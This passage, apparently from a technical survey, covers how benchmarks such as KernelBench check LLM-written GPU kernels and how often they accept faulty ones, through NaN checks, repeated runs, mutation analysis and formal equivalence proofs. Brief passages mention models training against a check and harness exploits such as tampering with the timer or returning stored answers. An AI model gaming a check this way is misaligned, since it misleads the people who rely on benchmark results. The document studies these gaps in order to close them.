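KernelBench's random inputs never contain NaNs, so its check misses this fault. Adding NaNs to the inputs would make the check reject correct kernels too, as happened in Sarkar's tests with non-finite inputs. Comparing the positions of NaNs in the outputs avoids these false rejections.

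Non-finite values can also arise from finite inputs. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested 838 generated CUDA kernels, of which 548 passed a first test with five random inputs. On more varied finite inputs, 41 of the 548 had NaNs or infinities in different places from the reference. One candidate from CUDA-L1 divides an array by its norm and, unlike the reference, adds 10^-12 to avoid dividing by zero. On extremely small inputs, the infinities in the two versions' outputs did not match. The candidate's behavior is arguably better here, so a mismatch can reflect a design choice even when the check needs no tolerance.

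### The same bytes on every run

A race condition occurs when two threads use the same memory location in an unpredictable order. For example, a kernel that adds up a row in shared memory may lack a barrier, so some threads read partial sums before others have written them. The output can then change from run to run, as it can when a kernel reads uninitialized memory. To catch both faults, the tester runs the kernel several times on the same input and compares the outputs byte for byte.

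Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the company's own account, describes the kernel that overran its shared memory. The kernel fused a linear layer, dropout and softmax on an AMD MI300X, exceeded the limit by 256 bytes and had a measured speedup of 104.89x. Its garbage output passed at a tolerance of 1e-3 because the correct values were only about 0.00006. Wafer became suspicious of the speed and later added a check that rejects a kernel if any bit of its output differs between runs.

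Wafer blames two small arrays that lay beyond the memory limit, but the running time of 0.020 milliseconds suggests a bigger failure. The matrix product alone needs about 69 billion operations, so to finish that quickly the kernel would have had to run at about 20 times the chip's peak fp32 speed. More likely, it skipped the multiplication and left old data in its output array.

A few repeated runs can miss a rare race. If a race changes the output in one run out of a hundred, five runs have about a 5% chance of exposing it and 100 runs about 63%. Repeated runs also don't catch kernels that return the same wrong answer every time.

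Some correct kernels fail this check. When many threads use atomic additions to update one total in memory, the hardware guarantees that no addition is lost, but it does not fix their order, so the total can differ in its last digits from run to run. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a proposal for written kernel specifications, cites measurements in which PyTorch's scatter_reduce varied by up to about 3e-6 and its index_add by up to about 5e-6. Preventing this variation can slow a kernel down. In another measurement the paper cites, making the backward pass of FlashAttention-3 deterministic reduced its throughput by up to 37.9%.

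Veit proposes labeling each kernel according to whether its results are bitwise identical across runs, vary by at most 1e-7, or carry no guarantee. The 1e-7 limit is of little use in fp32, where a difference in the last bit can exceed it. If the task does not require determinism, a tester can treat changing output as a warning and compare the variation with the rounding error that reordering a sum could cause. Variation from atomic additions stays within that bound, while many races exceed it. This approach is less likely to reject correct kernels, but it requires a tolerance.

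### Inputs and output arrays

A kernel should normally leave its inputs unchanged, because other parts of a network may still need them. To check this, the tester copies the inputs before the call and compares the bytes afterwards. One ReLU candidate from CUDA-L1 overwrote its input with the result. KernelBench's inputs were nonnegative, so their values stayed the same. Li, Song and colleagues ran the candidate on 1.6 billion numbers, about half of them negative, and it changed 805 million of them.

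A kernel can also return the same output array on every call. Each result is correct when the harness reads it, but the next call overwrites it. To catch this, the tester calls the kernel twice and checks whether the two outputs share memory. The first output has to stay in use during the second call, or PyTorch might give a correct kernel the same address twice. Shah and Shrestha found this fault in a matrix multiplication kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04x, which they attribute to reusing the array.

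A harness can detect output elements that a kernel never wrote by filling the output array with NaN before the kernel runs. This requires the harness to supply the array, but KernelBench's candidates allocate their own. If a candidate allocates through PyTorch, turning on PyTorch's deterministic mode fills its new arrays with NaN.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the share of nonzero elements in the output with the share in the reference. They can't require 100% because some correct outputs contain many zeros. For example, the product of two upper-triangular matrices is zero below the diagonal, and a correct kernel in their tests wrote only 50.01% of its output. Their method misses unwritten elements that still hold old nonzero values. Filling the output with NaN before running the kernel would expose them.

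### Mathematical invariants

Many operations have a property that every correct output must satisfy. The elements of a softmax row sum to 1, and a row has an L2 norm of 1 after L2 normalization. Checking the row sums caught both softmax kernels that had passed KernelBench's absolute tolerance. Other checks compare two runs. For example, adding the same number to every element of a row should not change its softmax.

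Veit points out that these checks still need a small allowance for rounding, which is easy to choose because the correct value is known in advance. When softmax outputs are in bf16, rounding them can shift a row's sum by at most 0.4%. A kernel can satisfy an invariant and still be wrong. For example, if a softmax kernel returns 1/n for every element of a row of length n, the row still sums to 1.

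Matrix multiplication has an invariant that tests the whole result. If C = AB, then

Cr = A(Br)

for every vector r. Freivalds' algorithm chooses r at random and compares the two sides. For n × n matrices, this takes on the order of n² operations, while recomputing the product takes about n³. If r consists of random zeros and ones and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product fails with a probability of at least one half. Ten independent vectors therefore miss it at most once in 1,024 tries.

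Veit timed the check in fp32 on an H100. With ten vectors, it took 8.1% as long as the multiplication for n = 4,096 and 0.48% as long for n = 32,768. Testing the vectors one at a time instead of combining them into a matrix increased the time for n = 4,096 to 55% of the multiplication time. In floating point, both sides contain rounding errors, so the comparison needs a tolerance and can miss small errors in C.

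### Memory and race detectors

Some faults have no visible effect on the output during a test. A thread that reads past the end of an array may happen to find a harmless value there. A detector can catch this by monitoring the memory accesses themselves. The manual for NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes four tools:

- Memcheck reports accesses that are misaligned or outside allocated memory.
- Racecheck reports threads that use the same location in shared memory without proper synchronization.
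- Initcheck reports reads of main GPU memory that nothing has written.
- Synccheck reports invalid uses of barriers and other synchronization functions.

NVIDIA gives an example of an off-by-one error in a kernel that scales an array. The kernel starts more threads than the array has elements and checks their positions with the wrong condition, so thread 512 accesses array[512], just past the end.

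Memcheck can miss an out-of-bounds access when two arrays are next to each other in memory, because the access falls inside the second array and looks valid. It has an option that adds padding after each array to prevent this. Overflows in PyTorch programs can also go unreported, because PyTorch requests large blocks of memory and divides them up itself. Its developers discovered this when a memory checker failed to find a corruption bug. The PyTorch code change *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging* introduced a setting that makes each array a separate allocation.

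Racecheck monitors only the GPU's fast on-chip memory, so it misses races in main GPU memory, where thread blocks usually exchange data. PyTorch's `cuda._sanitizer` reports a possible race when two streams use the same array without synchronization. It tracks whole operations, so it does not check for races between the threads of a single kernel.

None of these tools checks whether the values are correct, so a kernel with the wrong formula can pass all of them. They also cover only the inputs the tester runs, while a proof of race freedom covers every input that meets its assumptions. Li, Song and colleagues got usable results from Compute Sanitizer for 778 kernels, and it flagged 50 of them. In two kernels that had passed the first five tests, it found faults that no other method in the study found. It took about 89 hours of GPU time per 1,000 kernels, compared with about 25 for five random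 tests.

### The audit of accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha combined exact checks with tolerance-based ones in a verifier with twelve gates, each testing one property. The gates implement Veit's specification as automated tests. In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha reported the results of running the verifier on Triton kernels from a public dataset.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) created the dataset in *Dr. Kernel* to prepare a language model for reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-5 about 8,000 tasks and let it revise each kernel over five rounds, with feedback on errors and speed. Their test environment, KernelGYM, compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs and times only the kernels that pass.

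Shah and Shrestha started with 3,134 kernels for matrix products, attention, softmax, scans, normalization, convolutions and reductions. They removed 164 kernels without a positive recorded speedup, 51 whose tasks had no floating-point input to vary, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment. They ran the remaining 2,638 kernels on a B200 GPU.

| What the gate checks | Kernels that failed | Share of applicable kernels |
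|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities match the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on random and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct results in other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| An fp32 accumulator for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordered sums within a derived error bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct results in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Tiny "subnormal" numbers handled like the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
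| Correct sum on an input chosen to expose a bad order | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical bytes over five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Correct gradients | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Compiled kernel within hardware limits | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last two gates did not apply because the dataset contains only forward passes and has no data on how the compiled kernels use hardware resources. In all, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one gate.

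The 39.5% figure covers 1,043 kernels that would fail at any tolerance. Of these, 868 mishandled non-finite values, 126 gave inconsistent output, 62 did not run, 25 reused an output array and 16 caused a CUDA error, with some kernels in two groups. Shah and Shrestha left out the subnormal gate because many production kernels deliberately replace subnormal numbers with zero. Including it would raise the share to 43.7%.

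They also applied their own version of KernelBench's check to the same kernels. With a tolerance of 1e-2, this check accepted 2,472 kernels, including 1,487 that the verifier rejected. Only 14 kernels failed the check but passed the verifier. When they tightened the fp32 tolerance to 1e-4, 1,263 kernels still passed the check but failed the verifier.

To check that their version of KernelBench's test was faithful, Shah and Shrestha ran the original code on 1,030 of the kernels. The two versions gave the same result for 98.5% of them. This supports the count of kernels that the standard test accepts, but it doesn't show that the verifier's rejections were correct.

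### Testing the verifier

Some of the evidence for the rejections comes from 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that returns its input, one that caches an answer, and one that replaces an infinity with a finite number. The verifier rejects all 19 and accepts the correct reference, but we can infer little from 19 chosen examples about how often it misses other faults.

As a positive control, Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own kernels through the ten gates used in the audit, and all seven passed every gate that applied. The control is weaker than it looks. They had used six of the kernels to set the tolerances, so only the seventh tested the tolerances independently. The shape gate applied to just one kernel. It had flagged another for not checking that two dimensions matched, but it no longer applied after they added the check to both the kernel and its reference.

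The exact checks need no calibration, so all seven results on them can be counted. But the same people wrote the kernels and the verifier, and they knew that the kernels had to propagate NaNs. Running established libraries such as Liger or vLLM through the same checks would show whether expert-written kernels also fail the non-finite check.

Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be clearly broken, 8 to have faults whose seriousness depends on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the strict count. They chose the sample to cover every kind of failure, so these proportions do not give an error rate for the whole audit.

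The dataset has no column for correctness, so the recorded speedup is the only evidence that the kernels had already been accepted. The inference is reasonable because KernelGYM times only kernels that pass. But Shah and Shrestha could not read the output of one kernel with a recorded speedup, and 166 of the 2,638 failed their loose KernelBench check. Differences in hardware, software or random inputs may explain some of these failures, but a recorded speedup does not guarantee that a kernel is correct.

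The results varied with the collection of kernels. On an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of 245 sampled kernels from the same dataset failed at least one gate. Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana's archive and set aside precision failures, which affected every kernel because all of them support only fp32. Of these kernels, 20.2% failed at least one other gate. Most of those failures involved shape, and the breakdown lists none for non-finite values, so the most common fault in the main audit may be much rarer in other collections.

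### Whether a replacement must propagate NaNs

Non-finite handling accounts for 868 of the 1,043 kernels in the strict count. Without that check, 229 kernels (8.7%) remain. Removing the requirement for identical bytes as well leaves 103 (3.9%). Of these, 62 did not run, some probably because of the software setup. Removing the non-finite check lowers the broader figure less, from 62.1% to 42.9%, but most of the remaining checks there use tolerances.

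Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module should do whatever the module does. If the module returns NaN and the replacement returns an ordinary number, a program that uses the replacement behaves differently. A NaN is also a sign to developers that something has gone wrong. Shah and Shrestha found two of their own bugs this way. In one, a parameter drifted until a running state grew without limit, and NaNs appeared around training step 250. A kernel that replaced them with ordinary numbers could have hidden the error while training continued on bad data.

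Mixed-precision training in fp16 depends on the same signal. It multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. When an infinity or NaN appears in the gradients, the training program skips the update and reduces the factor. A kernel that removes the non-finite value can prevent this correction.

However, KernelBench-style tasks include no instructions about NaNs and use only finite test inputs. A developer can reasonably assume finite inputs, as Li, Song and colleagues did in their study. PyTorch itself handles NaNs inconsistently across hardware. Veit cites tests in which its batch normalization on an AMD chip replaced NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data, and its reshape operation on Apple hardware turned them into zeros. Under this view, most of the 868 kernels violated a requirement that was not part of their tasks.

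The audit therefore shows that the standard test does not check how kernels handle non-finite values. The 39.5% figure is not the share of kernels that return wrong numbers on ordinary inputs. Propagating NaNs is still a sensible requirement for a kernel that will run in training, and it usually slows the kernel only slightly.

A benchmark can settle the dispute by stating the rule in the task. Veit suggests that a kernel declare whether it propagates non-finite values, masks them or raises an error. Minus infinity needs its own rule in attention and softmax, where programs routinely use it to give a position zero weight. A kernel that mishandles it there is wrong on ordinary inputs, but the count of 868 failures doesn't separate minus infinity from plus infinity and NaN.

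## Measuring checkers with planted faults

A new set of inputs or a stricter tolerance usually catches faults that the old check missed, but a few examples don't show how many faults the new check still misses. Mutation analysis measures this by running the checker on many copies of a correct kernel, called mutants, each with one small fault added. The checker's score is the share of mutants it rejects. Software engineers have scored test suites this way for decades, but the method needs several changes before it works on numerical code.

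### Scoring a numerical checker

In ordinary software, a test catches a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original program's. Two correct kernels also give different results, so a kernel mutant is caught only if the difference exceeds the tolerance. Whether it is caught then depends on which output the tester compares it with. Li, Song and colleagues, who planted faults in kernels for their KernelMutate study, give an example with both tolerances at 0.01. The reference returns 1, the original kernel returns 1.019 and the mutant returns 0.981. Both kernels are within the tolerance of the reference, but they differ from each other by 0.038, almost twice what the tolerance allows. A tester comparing the mutant with the original kernel would reject it, but the benchmark compares it with the reference and accepts it.

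Some mutants contain no fault. Swapping two block indices throughout a kernel, for example, changes which block does which part of the work but leaves the output the same. Other mutants have a fault that doesn't affect the output, such as writing past the end of an array into unused memory. Comparing outputs can't catch either kind, and counting them would lower every checker's score. Du and colleagues therefore count a mutant only if they have a witness for it, meaning a specific input that passes their validity gate and makes the mutant fail.

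The study covers 188 tasks from KernelBench's first two levels. PyTorch's own versions of these operations call closed-source libraries, which outsiders can't mutate, so OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol wrote a CUDA kernel for each task. An automatic check compared each kernel with the benchmark's reference and rejected the wrong ones, including a normalization kernel that divided by a sum instead of a mean. The remaining code was then matched against 124 rules for patterns such as a plus sign, a loop bound or a barrier, and every match produced one mutant.

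| Stage | Mutants remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated | 10,303 |
| Compiled successfully | 8,709 |
| Distinct from the original and from each other | 8,253 |
| With a witness | 7,384 |

Du and colleagues compared the compiled programs to find duplicates. Compilation was also the slowest step. PyTorch's usual route takes about 200 seconds per mutant, or 24 days for the whole set. NVIDIA's runtime compiler takes 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about 14 minutes in total.

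### What KernelBench's original check misses

With five random inputs per task and both tolerances at 1e-2, the check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 mutants, or 16.9%. On half the tasks it missed less than about 10%. On the worst tasks, mostly transposed convolutions and long reductions, it missed 40% to 73%. Miss rates also differ greatly between families of faults. The counts of missed mutants below are calculated from the percentages Du and colleagues report, and the breakdown leaves out 22 mutants.

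| Family | Example of a planted fault | Mutants with a witness | Missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus instead of plus | 3,349 | 8.7% | 291 |
| Indexing | Wrong axis or row length | 749 | 14.4% | 108 |
| Semantic | ReLU left out | 858 | 14.9% | 128 |
| Boundary | Last loop step skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% | 397 |
| Synchronization | Barrier removed | 400 | 27.8% | 111 |
| Precision | Result stored through fp16 | 271 | 78.6% | 213 |

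Swapping an arithmetic operator usually changes almost every output, so random inputs expose most of these faults. The faults they miss tend to have tiny effects. For example, if a normalization kernel subtracts a small constant such as 0.00001 from the variance instead of adding it, the adjusted variance shifts by 0.00002, which matters only if the variance is tiny.

A wrong index usually also changes the output, because it reads a different random number. But a kernel that confuses the number of rows with the number of columns is still right on a square matrix, and one that misreads only the last row when searching for a maximum is wrong only if the maximum is in that row. Semantic faults change what the kernel computes in particular circumstances. For example, one rule makes a search for the largest element return the last of several equal maxima instead of the first. Random inputs rarely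 expose this fault because random numbers almost never tie.

Boundary faults affect the end of an array or loop. If the sum used to average 121 similar positive numbers omits one, the average falls by about 0.8%, which is within a 1% tolerance. Other boundary faults are in the code for incomplete blocks, which doesn't run when the size is a multiple of the block size, as most of the benchmark's sizes are.

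A missing barrier causes a race, but on small workloads the writing thread often finishes before the others read its result. Even when it doesn't, the old value may be close to the new one, since partial sums of random numbers from one distribution are all about the same size. Giving one thread large numbers and another small ones makes the difference visible.

The high miss rate for precision faults is largely due to one mutation rule, which converts each result to fp16 before storing it. The check missed 169 of this rule's 183 mutants and about half of the other precision mutants. If this rounding is the kernel's last step, a check with a 1% tolerance can detect it only when the output overflows fp16. Many of the 169 are therefore shortcuts that KernelBench's original tolerance was meant to allow.

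### Auditing a stricter checker

Researchers can also use the same mutants to score a proposed repair to a checker. Zhang and colleagues multiply KernelBench's inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1 and tighten the fp32 tolerance to 1e-3. Du and colleagues tested this version on a combined set of 8,215 mutants from single operations and whole networks, and found that it caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than the original check. The tighter tolerance, a change to one constant, contributed 4.5 points, and the additional inputs contributed 4.0. Either change alone would catch some of the same faults, and the calculation credits these to whichever change it adds first, so the split could shift a little if the order were reversed.

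Multiplying an array by a constant leaves its shape and the relative sizes of its elements unchanged, so it does little to expose a skipped last element or a fault in the code for incomplete blocks. Du and colleagues say that no number of constants would expose these faults. A large value in the last position, as in the softmax test set, can expose many of them without changing the array's shape.

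The rest may not be faults under that benchmark's rules, because Zhang and colleagues allow kernels that work only for the task's shape. A tester who accepts that rule should remove every mutant whose only witness has a different shape before scoring the checker.

A checker can also score high by rejecting too much, since one that failed every kernel would catch all the mutants. The reconstructed fuzzer in the audit reached 86.2%, but some of its inputs were so harsh that correct kernels failed too. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on correct kernels.

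### Choosing inputs from the results

Running every mutant on every input produces a table that shows which inputs catch which faults. Du and colleagues used this table to choose a small test suite for each task. Their method first picks the input that catches the most mutants, then the one that catches the most of those remaining, and so on.

| Inputs per task | All mutants caught | Held-out mutants caught |
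|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 5 random | 83.1% | 82.9% |

One well-chosen input did better than five random ones. The typical pair of inputs is one random input and one aimed at a particular part of the kernel, such as its last row.

The 100% is unsurprising, because a mutant counts only if some input in the collection catches it, so a large enough selection from that collection must catch every mutant that counts. The held-out figures are a fairer test because Du and colleagues chose the inputs using half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half. Both halves still come from the same kernels and the same rules, so 94.8% shows that the inputs catch similar faults elsewhere in a known kernel, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch faults in a new task or faults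 of a new kind.

Li, Song and colleagues ranked types of test using mutants from some tasks, then checked the ranking on mutants from other tasks, using only those that had survived a first round of five random inputs. For 51 of the 75 mutants, at least one of the eight highest-ranked types was known to expose the fault. The records for the other 24 are incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

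Language models can also write the inputs. Du and colleagues took 1,154 mutants that had passed the official check and measured how many each approach could catch:

- Random fuzzing caught 21.6%.
- A model that knew only that the existing tests might miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%.
- A model that received the list of fault families and the limit on harsh inputs caught 61.0%.
- A model that saw examples of the mutated code caught 57.3%.

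The paper concludes that general knowledge of faults is more useful than specific examples, perhaps because the model wrote tests that fitted the examples too closely. The evidence for this is weak, because the model given the list of fault families accumulated more test suites per task, which could easily account for its lead of less than four points.

### Faults inside whole networks

In KernelBench's Level 3 tasks, a fault's effect must pass through every later layer of a network to reach the output. Du and colleagues planted faults in 48 of these networks and obtained 12,361 distinct mutants. Among the 8,519 with a witness, the official inputs missed 17.3%, almost the same share as for single operations.

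If every distinct mutant counts, whether or not it has a witness, 43.0% survived in networks and 25.7% in single operations. Most of this gap comes from mutants without a witness, which make up 31% of the distinct mutants in networks but only 11% in single operations. The search for witnesses was much less thorough in networks, with two to four targeted suites per network. The mutants without a witness could be harmless changes or faults that no input has yet exposed, so the true miss rate for networks could be slightly or far higher than for single operations.

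The share of planted faults that went undetected varied greatly between networks, from about 90% in VGG-19 and SqueezeNet to 14% in SwinMLP and 11% in ResNet-18. Depth alone does not explain the difference, since ResNet-18 and SwinMLP run 51 and 71 kernels in sequence. Du and colleagues attribute it to long chains of similar layers without normalization. In an untrained network with such chains, the signal from the input can shrink at every layer until its effect on the output is smaller than the absolute tolerance, and then almost any fault in an early layer goes undetected. Normalization restores the signal's scale along the way. A fault's position in the network matters less. Between 44% and 49% of faults in the first half of a network went undetected, compared with 39% in the last quarter.

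### Released kernels under fuller tests

Planted faults show what a checker can miss. To see what checks had missed in practice, Li, Song and colleagues tested 838 LLM-written CUDA kernels that had already passed their developers' checks. Of these, 85 came from CUDA-L1, 227 from Sakana's archive and 526 from samples the KernelBench team published.

A first test used five random inputs and a tolerance of 1e-4 for fp32. It accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and gave no verdict on 113, often because the harness could not give the candidate and the reference the same weights. Using 32 random inputs raised the number of rejected kernels only from 177 to 179. The researchers then ran the accepted kernels on very large and very small values, different sign patterns, arrays that were mostly empty, and other number formats. They also applied testing methods from several other groups.

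| Result for the 548 accepted kernels | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in fp32 | 136 | 24.8% |
| Failed only in fp16 or bf16 | 362 | 66.1% |
| Flagged only by another group's method | 12 | 2.2% |
| No failure found | 38 | 6.9% |

Of the 362 kernels in the second row, 359 did not run on 16-bit inputs, although the reference did. The other three ran and returned a different result. One of the 359 is a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with a custom ReLU kernel. It agreed with the reference on all 48 fp32 inputs in a separate test but does not run on 16-bit inputs because its code accepts only fp32. A user who tries bf16 gets an error message instead of a wrong answer. KernelBench's public evaluation of its samples used fp32, and Li, Song and colleagues found no promise from the other developers to support other formats. The restriction makes the kernel less useful as a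 replacement, but it is a bug only if the task required 16-bit formats.

The 136 fp32 failures are more serious, but not all of them are bugs either. The study assumes that a kernel must handle every finite input, which the developers may never have intended. One CUDA-L1 candidate exceeded the tolerance at 403 of about 277 million output elements, by at most 0.00023. The cause is unknown but could be ordinary rounding. The CUDA-L1 candidate whose infinities didn't match the reference's on extremely small inputs was running PyTorch's own code at the size tested, not its custom kernel.

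A test by Li, Song and colleagues also gives direct evidence of possible false alarms. They ran their full test suite on 16 kernels that another project had labeled correct, and it flagged seven, always on inputs close to overflow. They had no validity gate. The 136 is therefore a count of kernels to investigate, and the number of real bugs among them depends on what the task requires, as with the NaN failures in Shah and Shrestha's audit.

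One candidate for MobileNetV1, another image classifier, passed all 24 scored tests without running its custom kernel. The kernel fused a convolution, batch normalization and ReLU, but the program called only PyTorch's layers. When the researchers connected the kernel, it returned an array of 32 × 224 × 224 numbers instead of 10 × 32 × 112 × 112, because it didn't account for the batch of ten images or the convolution's step size. The next layer then stopped with an error. A reachability check would have found that the kernel never ran, whereas more numerical tests of the original program would not, whatever inputs they used.

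### Planted and natural faults

The usual defense of mutation analysis is that tests that catch many small planted faults, called mutants, also catch real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 357 real faults from five Java programs. A real fault is coupled to a set of mutants if a test that catches all the mutants also catches the real fault. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants, another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation rules, and 17% had no link to mutants. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage.

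*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites later research in which this correlation was weak when the number of tests was held constant. A larger suite catches more faults of every kind, which can make the mutation score look more informative than it is. This objection applies less to the main comparisons by Du and colleagues, because their two chosen inputs did better than five random ones and changing the tolerance adds no tests.

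Nobody has done a study like that of Just and colleagues for generated GPU kernels. As a small check, Du and colleagues asked a language model for optimized kernels for 60 tasks, without showing it their list of faults. Three kernels were wrong. One did not compile, one crashed because it loaded several numbers at once from a misaligned address, and one returned wrong values after a fused matrix product and normalization. The faults in the two that compiled fit the families in the table, but two faults are far too few to test the table.

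The mutated kernels are also simpler than the ones that win benchmarks. gpt-5.6-sol wrote them as plain CUDA, so they had no tensor-core instructions and no code that loads one block of data while computing on another. Faults in such code could be common in fast kernels, but the 16.9% does not include them. It also does not include faults that involve several places in the code at once.

The mix of natural faults may also differ from that of planted ones. *Racer* (2026), which describes a symbolic kernel checker, reports 82 bugs in production kernels from 23 libraries. Race and memory diagnostics exposed 35 of them (43%). Among the mutants with a witness, only 5% are synchronization faults and another 23% are boundary faults, many of which cause bad memory accesses. The 82 bugs are not a random sample either, because the tool is better at finding some kinds of bugs than others.

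The choice of rules strongly affects the overall miss rate. Arithmetic faults account for 45% of the mutants with a witness, mainly because kernels contain many plus signs and multiplications. Giving each of the six families equal weight would raise the miss rate from 16.9% to 27.9%. The rate is probably also higher because Du and colleagues added some rules after studying which mutants had survived, and others to target numerically subtle places.

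Miss rates vary between sets of mutants. Li, Song and colleagues planted 1,646 faults in 90 of the fastest generated kernels from an earlier collection. A check using five random inputs and a tolerance of 1e-2 missed 77 of the 616 mutants known to differ from the original, or 12.5%. Another 450 mutants also passed, but no one established whether they were faulty. If all of them were, the miss rate would be 49%. The check again missed numerical faults, such as a lower-precision accumulator, most often (10 of 23, compared with about one in nine for arithmetic and parallelism faults). A fixed check with the same tolerance caught only 61% of Shi's mutants, though the kernels, formats and inputs were different.

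A small set of planted bugs is even less informative. Li, Song and colleagues ran eleven testing strategies on the ten faulty kernels from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Every strategy caught all ten, including the one with five random inputs, so the test could not rank the strategies.

It's also unclear how much planted faults help in finding natural ones. Li, Song and colleagues used their mutants to decide which tests to run on each of the 838 released kernels. The chosen tests flagged the same 692 kernels as the full test suite and took 26% less time. But combining two ordinary strategies, one for boundary values and one for number formats, would have flagged the same 692 without any information from mutants. For 16 of the kernels that passed the first test, the full suite found a failure in fp32, but the mutant-guided tests recorded one only in another format.

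### What a benchmark maintainer can conclude

A mutant that passes the official check but fails on a valid input proves that the check has a gap, and adding that input to the check is one way to close it. A maintainer can also use mutants to compare two checkers on the same faults, provided they report how many correct kernels each checker rejects.

A maintainer cannot work out from mutation scores alone how many accepted kernels are wrong, because that also depends on how many submissions were wrong. Suppose a check misses 16.9% of faulty kernels and accepts every correct one. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are faulty, about 17 of them pass alongside 900 correct kernels, so 1.8% of the accepted kernels are wrong. If 500 are faulty, 14.5% of the accepted kernels are wrong. Real faults may also be harder to catch than planted ones, especially if a model has trained against the check.

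The rate for each fault family is more useful than the total because different families need different repairs. If the checker misses boundary faults, the maintainer can put large values at the ends of the test arrays or, if the task allows it, test other shapes. If it misses precision faults, the maintainer can tighten the tolerance or add a rule that permits the lower precision. Before making these changes, the maintainer should remove mutants that the task's rules allow, such as kernels that work only in the prescribed shape.

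The whole study took about 30 hours on one H100, so a maintainer can repeat it whenever the tolerance or the inputs change. But it tests only the checker. The mutants contain ordinary mistakes and never tamper with the timer or return a stored answer, so the harness needs its own tests with known exploits.

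## Proving a kernel equivalent to its reference

KernelBench accepts faulty kernels, and Martínez and Sorensen conclude from this that fixed tests are not enough. A tester can add a case for a fault only after somebody has thought of that fault.

A proof instead shows that the kernel and the reference agree on every input that meets stated conditions. GPT-5.5's shortcut for ReLU returned its input unchanged, which is correct for every number between 0 and 1 but wrong for −1, so nobody could have proved it equal to ReLU.

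### A tiled sum

Suppose a kernel adds N numbers with T threads, and each thread handles a tile of B numbers, so that N = TB. Thread j computes

p_j = x_(jB) + x_(jB+1) + ... + x_(jB+B−1)

and stores the result in shared memory. After a barrier, thread 0 adds p_0, p_1 and so on up to p_(T−1). The reference adds all N numbers from left to right. Three steps prove that the two results are equal:

1. **Thread order.** Before the barrier, each thread writes only its own p_j, and no other thread reads it. After the barrier, only thread 0 works. The order in which the threads run therefore cannot change the result, and the rest of the proof can treat them as running one at a time.
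2. **Inner loop.** After k additions, thread j holds the sum of the first k numbers in its tile. This is true for k = 0, and each addition keeps it true, so after B additions the thread holds p_j.
3. **Outer loop.** After thread 0 has added m partial sums, its total is x_0 + ... + x_(mB−1). When m reaches T, this is the sum of all N numbers, because TB = N.

The proof covers all real inputs, all thread orders and every choice of T and B. It also shows which conditions the kernel needs. Step 1 fails without the barrier. Step 3 fails if the kernel splits an array of 1,000 numbers into tiles of 64 and rounds the number of tiles down to 15, because it then adds only 960 of the numbers.

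Step 3 relies on addition being associative, which floating-point addition is not. For example, the inputs could be −40,000, 0, 40,000 and 40,000, with tiles of two and every sum in fp16. The reference adds the inputs in order and gets −40,000, then 0, then 40,000, which is correct. The kernel's second tile adds up to 80,000, which exceeds fp16's limit of 65,504, so the kernel returns infinity. The proof is still valid, but only for real-number arithmetic, which has no overflow.

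### What the proof leaves to trust

The reference defines what is correct, so proving a kernel equivalent to it cannot show that the reference is badly chosen. For the three KernelBench tasks whose output is always zero, GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that return zeros, and a proof over the real numbers would certify them.

The proof also needs a mathematical model of the GPU, including what each instruction does and what a barrier guarantees. If the model is wrong, a kernel with a valid proof can still misbehave on the real chip. Most proofs concern either CUDA code or PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's compiler translates CUDA into. Another program then turns the PTX into machine code, and users have to trust that program too.

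The choice of arithmetic matters most for numerical kernels. Most verifiers treat values as real numbers because optimized kernels add in a different order from the reference. If they modeled floating-point arithmetic exactly, they would have to reject a tiled sum even when its rounding error is tiny.

### Volta: comparing formulas

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, an automatic checker whose first version appeared in November 2025. Volta takes two kernels in PTX, along with the launch dimensions and the sizes and locations of the arrays. It replaces every input number with a symbol and runs both kernels on the symbols.

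The threads take turns, and each runs until it reaches a barrier. Volta records which threads have used each memory location since they last synchronized, so it can report a race as soon as two accesses conflict. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock. If it finds neither error, it produces one formula for each output element. Driscoll and colleagues proved that every order of turns leads to the same formulas or to an error. They checked the central step of this argument with Agda, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

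Volta then compares the formulas. For a row of two numbers, a and b, a simple softmax kernel gives e^a / (e^a + e^b) as its first output. A kernel that subtracts the maximum, M, gives e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M)). The two are equal if

e^a (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M)) − e^(a−M) (e^a + e^b) = 0.

Multiplying this out gives e^(2a−M) + e^(a+b−M) − e^(2a−M) − e^(a+b−M), and all the terms cancel. In general, Volta has to decide whether a sum of the form

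p_1 e^(h_1) + ... + p_m e^(h_m)

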